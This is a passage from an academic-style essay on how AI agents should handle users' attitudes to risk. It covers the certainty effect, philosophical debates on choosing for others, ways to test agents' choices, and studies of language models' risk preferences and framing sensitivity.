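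Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite Holt and Laury's finding that lottery choices do little to explain what people say about risks in their lives. This could be a fault in the lotteries, the self-reports or both.

Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between people's willingness to take risks in different areas, such as driving, health and money, so a person's answer about one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. An agent that books flights and manages savings should ask about the user's willingness to take risks with each separately.

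A rating from 0 to 10 also can't reveal the certainty effect. Someone who shows it is cautious when a sure gain is on offer and bolder when both options are uncertain. Her past behaviour could reveal this only if she had faced a pair of related choices and the agent knew which options she had rejected.

### When the user's attitude is unknown

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma asks whether people who choose for someone else may use any rational attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to the other person's. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (2026), a Princeton student thesis on medical uses of AI, Zhou argues that the answer depends on the situation. If patients' attitudes to risk are known, the decision-maker should defer to them. If they are unknown and choices are frequent, she should maximise expected utility. For rare choices, she should avoid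 risk when many people are affected, but has more freedom when only a few are.

Buchak thinks we should defer to a person's attitude toward risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable one. She imagines a carpool driver who discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver can fix them and arrive late without asking anyone, even if the passengers would all have preferred to leave on time, but needs their permission to drive with the belts broken.

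Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak considers it reasonable to care up to roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. An agent at this limit would accept an even-chance trade only if the possible gain was more than five times the possible loss. To risk $750, for example, it would need an even chance of gaining more than $3,750.

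Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default protects people from losses but ignores the gains they miss. In Schwab's figures, a client who wanted the aggressive portfolio but got the conservative one would have ended up with less than half as much money. They argue that treating losses as worse than missed gains already assumes a strong aversion to risk. Buchak's example is also an easy case, because an injury is much worse than arriving late. Losing savings may not be so much worse than missing a gain.

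Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone else than the one with the highest expected utility. She finds this easier to justify when all the options are bad.

These disagreements matter less when an agent makes frequent, independent trades for one person. Even under the risk function p³, which is slightly more cautious than Buchak's limit, the 100 trades are worth about $5,100. The disagreements matter more when an agent makes a rare, large decision, such as where to put someone's entire pension.

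### Acting for two people at once

An agent that acts for several people also has to combine their attitudes to risk. One method is to form a single risk function for the group and apply it to everyone's total welfare. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging people's risk functions, with extra weight for the more cautious. Another method is to value each person's prospects using that person's own attitude to risk and add up the results.

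Mogensen shows that the two methods can disagree even if everyone has the same attitude. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok are equally wealthy, value money in the same way and would both give the usual answers to Allais's questions. An agent has to choose between two options for them, and a draw from 100 tickets determines what each of them wins:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
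|---|---|---|---|
| Option E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Option E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Afryea prefers Option F because it gives her a sure $1 million. Beom-seok also prefers it, because he would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. But on every ticket, both options pay the same two amounts and differ only in who gets which. An agent that considers only total welfare is therefore indifferent between them, whatever risk function it uses, and may choose Option E although both people prefer Option F.

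Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes requires an agent to consider each person's risks separately. This conflicts with the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters, since the outcomes are equally good on every ticket. Pettigrew replies that the agent has to justify its risk function, but not its choice, to the people affected. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy two people who both wanted the other option. He seems to be right if they are the agent's clients, because they asked it to act for them, not to maximise a total.

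His own method fails if some of the people affected may never exist, because they then have no well-defined expected welfare. This is a problem for climate policy, where Buchak also recommends caution, but hardly for an investment agent. In a later conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several.

### Checking an agent's choices

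An evaluator needs to know whether the designers meant an agent to copy its user, correct her or follow a fixed rule. Paired questions can then show whether it does. The 1979 questions about 3,000 and 4,000 have four possible pairs of answers:

| First choice | Second choice | What the answers are consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | The certainty effect |
| Sure 3,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | Expected utility with enough risk aversion |
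| 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | Maximising the average payoff, or mild risk aversion |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | The reverse effect, or a fault |

The evaluator should repeat the questions to separate a stable pattern from noise, and use sums like those the agent will handle. If the agent is supposed to copy its user, the user should answer the same questions. If it is a ready-made tool, its developers should publish its answers, because users can't tell from a label such as "conservative" whether the agent changes its preference when a sure gain is no longer available.

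If an agent shows the certainty effect, the evaluator should also test whether it can be exploited. The evaluator can offer it the two paid swaps from the money-pump argument and see whether it accepts both. A person might notice the trick after a few rounds, but software that trades all day could accept the same swaps thousands of times.

Rewording a question should not change an agent's choice if the outcomes and probabilities stay the same. To test this, the evaluator can describe treatments by survival rates and then by death rates, or state the overall chances of winning and then split them into two stages. Even an agent designed to copy its user's choices has little reason to copy the user's reactions to wording, since sellers could exploit them. The evaluator should also offer the same trade once and then as a series, and vary the user's savings and how correlated the trades' outcomes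 are. A good agent should respond to these changes because they are relevant to the decision.

Finally, the user should see the agent's paired choices side by side and say whether she accepts them or wants the agent to change one. In the experiments on revised choices, a single argument changed many people's answers, so she should read one argument for keeping the choices and one for changing them, then answer again a few weeks later.

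Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could also check with its user after a bad result, telling her how likely the result had been and asking whether she still wants it to make such decisions. If it asks only after losses, though, it will probably become too cautious. The evaluator should make sure it also asks after gains, and after safe choices that caused her to miss a gain.

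## Do language models show the certainty effect?

Many of the agents that now act for people run on language models, which learn from human writing. That writing includes people's reasoning about risk and many explanations of Allais's questions. A model might therefore reproduce the certainty effect, or it might have learned to avoid it by calculating average payoffs.

A model's own choices can also differ from the choices it predicts people would make. It might take the chance at 4,000 in both 1979 questions, but correctly predict that most people would take the sure 3,000. Someone who asks a model for advice, or lets it act for her without telling it how to choose, relies on the model's own choices. If she wants it to choose as she would, it has to predict her choices. A researcher who uses a model in place of human subjects also needs it to predict well.

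As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a 2026 model's own choices for the certainty effect with properly matched questions. Researchers have used other methods to measure how models handle risk, and some results make the effect unlikely in particular models.

### Following the average payoff

Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment found the sure amounts that people consider as good as various gambles. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) compares the median answers with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

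| Gamble | People | GPT-4o | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $100 | $14 | $5 | $5 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $36 | $50 | $50 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $78 | $95 | $95 |
| 99% chance of $200 | $188 | $198 | $198 |

A chooser who values every gamble by its average payoff cannot show the certainty effect. She takes the chance at 4,000 in both 1979 questions because it has the higher average each time. But the gambles given to GPT-4o have been in print since 1992, and it may have treated them as arithmetic exercises.

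Models that write out their reasoning before answering give similar results on newer gambles. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble whose average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below that sum. With reasoning switched on, the model nearly always took the option with the higher average, without being told to maximise money.

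Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, worded once as gains and once as losses. They also showed some gambles as lists of past payoffs. The choices of the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average payoff. For people, the correlation was 0.14. Conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, fell below 0.5 and often chose differently when the options were reordered. The highest correlation between any leading model's choices and people's was 0.42.

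One of the pairs offered a sure $3,500 or an 80% chance of $5,000, much like the 1979 question about a sure 3,000. Another offered a 34% chance of $96 or a 33% chance of $100, much like the second half of Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem. But neither pair had a matching question, so the answers could not show whether a model would reverse its preference.

A model can also look cautious until it has an average to calculate. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, so the average is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for their highest bid. With some randomness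 in their answers, 26 gave a finite sum, and the median bid was $10.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which gives it an average payoff of $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that average. Limiting the game can only make it worse, so nobody should offer more for the limited version, but many of the models did. Telling the models to answer like a human often lowered their bids but mostly left this pattern in place. The models could answer only with a number, so Huang and colleagues inferred their reasoning from how the bids changed.

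These results suggest that a reasoning model would advise most clients to gamble on the 4,000, although 80% of subjects in the 1979 study chose the sure option. That may be good advice for a client who would consider her own choice of the sure option a mistake, but it is bad advice for one who values security. Reasoning models would also be poor substitutes for human subjects in an experiment on the certainty effect, because they probably would not show it.

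### Putting the gamble in a story

People seldom bring an adviser a bare list of probabilities. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models worded scenarios with three options: a modest result for certain, a 50% chance of twice as much, and a 25% chance of four times as much. All three had the same average. Each scenario came in one version about gains and another about losses. The table shows how often the models, taken together, chose the certain option:

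| Scenario | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Border dispute, in English | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |

When Payne presented the same choices to GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as arithmetic, without a scenario, the models' responses no longer differed between gains and losses. He concludes that models learn attitudes to risk from the language used in particular situations, such as sport or war.

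The championship result is less striking because the two versions differ in more than wording. In the version about gains, the game is tied with two minutes left. In the other, the team is 15 points behind, and the certain option keeps it from falling another half point behind. Half a point matters little to a team about to lose by 15, so a coach has good reason to choose the risky option. Payne's scenarios also vary gains and losses but not probabilities, so they do not test the certainty effect.

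Still, a model that follows averages in an arithmetic problem may not do so when advising a client who describes her career. Instructions about mood can have an even larger effect. When Tak and colleagues told their model to act as if it were mildly afraid, it rejected every gamble. Someone who tells a model acting for her that she is nervous about money could get far more cautious choices than she wanted.

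### Why a good fit to prospect theory is not enough

Prospect theory predicts the certainty effect for people, but a model whose choices fit the theory doesn't necessarily show the effect. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested nine models on choices between a sure sum and an even chance of two outcomes, with stakes of up to £12. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of them. But five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 across the models, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people.

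Most of the models chose the guaranteed amount when the gamble had the same expected value, which partly explains why prospect theory fitted so well. A slightly concave utility function would produce the same choice. Every gamble had 50-50 odds, so the data do not show how a model compares an 80% chance with certainty, or a 20% chance with a 25% chance.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how good or bad each result would feel. When rating one result at a time, nearly all the models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, but most of their choices didn't show this difference. If a model advising a client describes how she would feel about losing, that description may therefore be of little use in predicting how the model would choose for her.

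Ge and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5.1 are a clearer example of the problem. The estimated exponent of its value function is 0.87 and its estimated weighting parameter γ is 0.81, almost the same as for their human participants (0.87 and 0.79). With those numbers, the formula predicts the certainty effect in the 1979 questions.

An agent that maximises its average payoff has an exponent and a γ of 1, and would not show the effect. In all three pairs of gambles that Ge and colleagues used, these values and the estimated ones favour the same option. If GPT-5.1 always picks that option, we can't tell from its answers which values describe it. Ge and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such estimates.

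A model can also fit prospect theory acceptably with parameters that predict no certainty effect at all. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated parameters for seven models from a standard series of lottery choices. Two of the models fitted too badly to interpret. For the other five, and for people in an earlier study, we can put the estimates into the 1979 questions and see which options they favour:

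| | Exponent of the value function | γ | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.670 | 0.685 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Only Mistral 7B should switch. The other four should take the 3,000 both times, which expected utility theory allows. These are predictions, and the models might answer the actual questions differently. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, which may have made them more cautious.

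The estimates also changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with phrases such as "likely" or "very unlikely". They had first measured the probability each model assigned to each phrase, so a model with a stable attitude to risk should have kept roughly the same parameters. A patient who reads that an operation will "probably" work could therefore get different advice than a patient who reads a percentage, even if the adviser takes both to mean the same chance.

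### What a valid test would need

Tak and colleagues came closest to a direct test by including the independence axiom in a set of questions about rationality. In one question, the model was instructed to maximise its monetary gain when choosing between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option stochastically dominates the second, and Allais would have chosen it too, so a model could answer such questions perfectly and still show the certainty effect.

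A better test needs a pair of questions that people would tend to answer inconsistently, with numbers that do not appear in textbooks. For example:

| Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|
| $640 for certain | 85% chance of $830 |
| 20% chance of $640 | 17% chance of $830 |

With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, prospect theory predicts a choice of the sure $640 in the first row and the chance at $830 in the second. A model that follows averages takes the chance at $830 in both. A model with a weak certainty effect would do the same if $640 were too low, so the experimenter should also vary the safer prize until the model changes its choice. If the model maximises expected utility, it switches at the same safer prize in both rows, and that prize is $705.50 if it follows averages. If it shows the certainty effect, it switches at a smaller prize in the row where that prize is certain.

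Common consequence questions need similar treatment, because the two effects do not always occur together. The experimenter could also replace the sure prize with a 99% chance of winning it, to test whether certainty itself matters.

Researchers should ask the model each question many times, in separate conversations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's majority test would then help separate a real reversal from noise. The test is more reliable here than with groups of people because every answer comes from the same model. Setting the model to give its most likely answer every time would hide how close the choice was.

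Experiments also have to vary the order of the options. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), some models, including Google's Gemma 4, are severely biased by an option's position or label, which matters most when the options are nearly identical. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a milder case in a decision model called Jev. In a question about losses, Jev chose the certain option all 250 times when that option came first, but gambled 15 of 250 times when the gamble came first. Jev also chose the certain option in all 500 trials about gains. That choice could be plain risk aversion, since the experiment did not lower the chance of winning in both options to see whether Jev would switch.

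Finally, tests should present the same pair as bare numbers, as a story and in more than one language. In *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues describe a comparison by Song and colleagues in which GPT-4o and o1-mini were more risk-averse than people, and behaved less like people in Chinese than in English. If a reversal appears in only one version, it may be a reaction to the wording.

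Even a stable reversal would not show which axiom the model breaks. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who kept independence and explained Allais's pattern as a failure of completeness, meaning that the person cannot fully rank the options. An experimenter could explore this by letting the model answer that neither option is better, then checking whether a small increase in one prize makes the model prefer that option.

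### Alignment training and caution

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this training can change how they handle money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five tasks, repeating each task 100 times. In one task, the model had $10 and could invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the investment and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount invested. The investment gains about 15 cents per dollar on average. Some models always invested everything, and others invested little or nothing.

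Ouyang and colleagues then gave five models further training on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%. The models remained more cautious even when prompted to seek risk. In a more realistic task, models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and forecast the companies' spending on equipment and buildings. A moderate amount of the training sometimes improved the forecasts, but too much made them consistently too low.

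This is evidence about risk aversion in general, because the tasks cannot show whether a model that invests less has become equally cautious about all gambles or has developed a special liking for sure sums. Either way, a company that updates its model to make it safer may also change the investment advice its customers receive, and a customer who asks for more risk may not get it. An update could also change the answers of every simulated subject at once, which is a problem for researchers who use models as stand-ins for people.

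### Predicting what people will choose

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict and simulate human choices between gambles. The models' answers followed average payoffs more closely than people's real choices did. Liu and colleagues also had models infer people's preferences from their choices. The models' inferences closely matched those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

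A model with this tendency would underestimate the certainty effect in a simulated experiment. It could also misjudge a user's preferences, as some reward-learning systems would. Because she once took a sure sum, it could wrongly choose the smaller prize for her when no option is certain.

Training a model on human choices should help it predict them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

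Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that accurate predictions do not make Centaur a model of the human mind. They found, for instance, that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people typically manage about seven. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur generated a whole series of choices on its own, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. This matters more for simulated experiments than Bowers's objection does. Centaur's published predictions, by contrast, usually start from a real person's earlier choices, which reveal a lot about what that person will do next.

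Centaur could therefore be useful for predicting a person's next choice but unreliable as a substitute for a group of human subjects. High average accuracy also doesn't show that it captures the certainty effect. The choices13k problems in its training data rarely test for that effect.

Ellis and Huang (2026) did include such pairs in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, where they tested models as delegates. Their 267 American participants made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 similar choices. Six of the questions in each set came from the design that McGranaghan and colleagues used to connect common ratio and common consequence problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict each person's later choices from either their earlier choices or their instructions.

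Claude predicted correctly 74% of the time when given the earlier choices and 71% when given the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy with instructions. GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Guessing would be right half the time, so these predictions are useful but far from perfect. The overall rate also does not show whether Claude predicted people's reversals.

People who often showed patterns like Allais's were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Wanting a sure sum when one is available and the larger prize when none is available is harder to explain than "avoid risk" or "take the higher average", particularly for someone who has never noticed choosing this way. Instructions written by an AI system worked about as well as the earlier choices, so the problem seems to be what people write, not that such preferences can't be put into words.

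A few real choices therefore seem to be a better starting point than a written description for a delegate that is supposed to copy its user. But about a quarter of the participants were easier to predict from their instructions. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.
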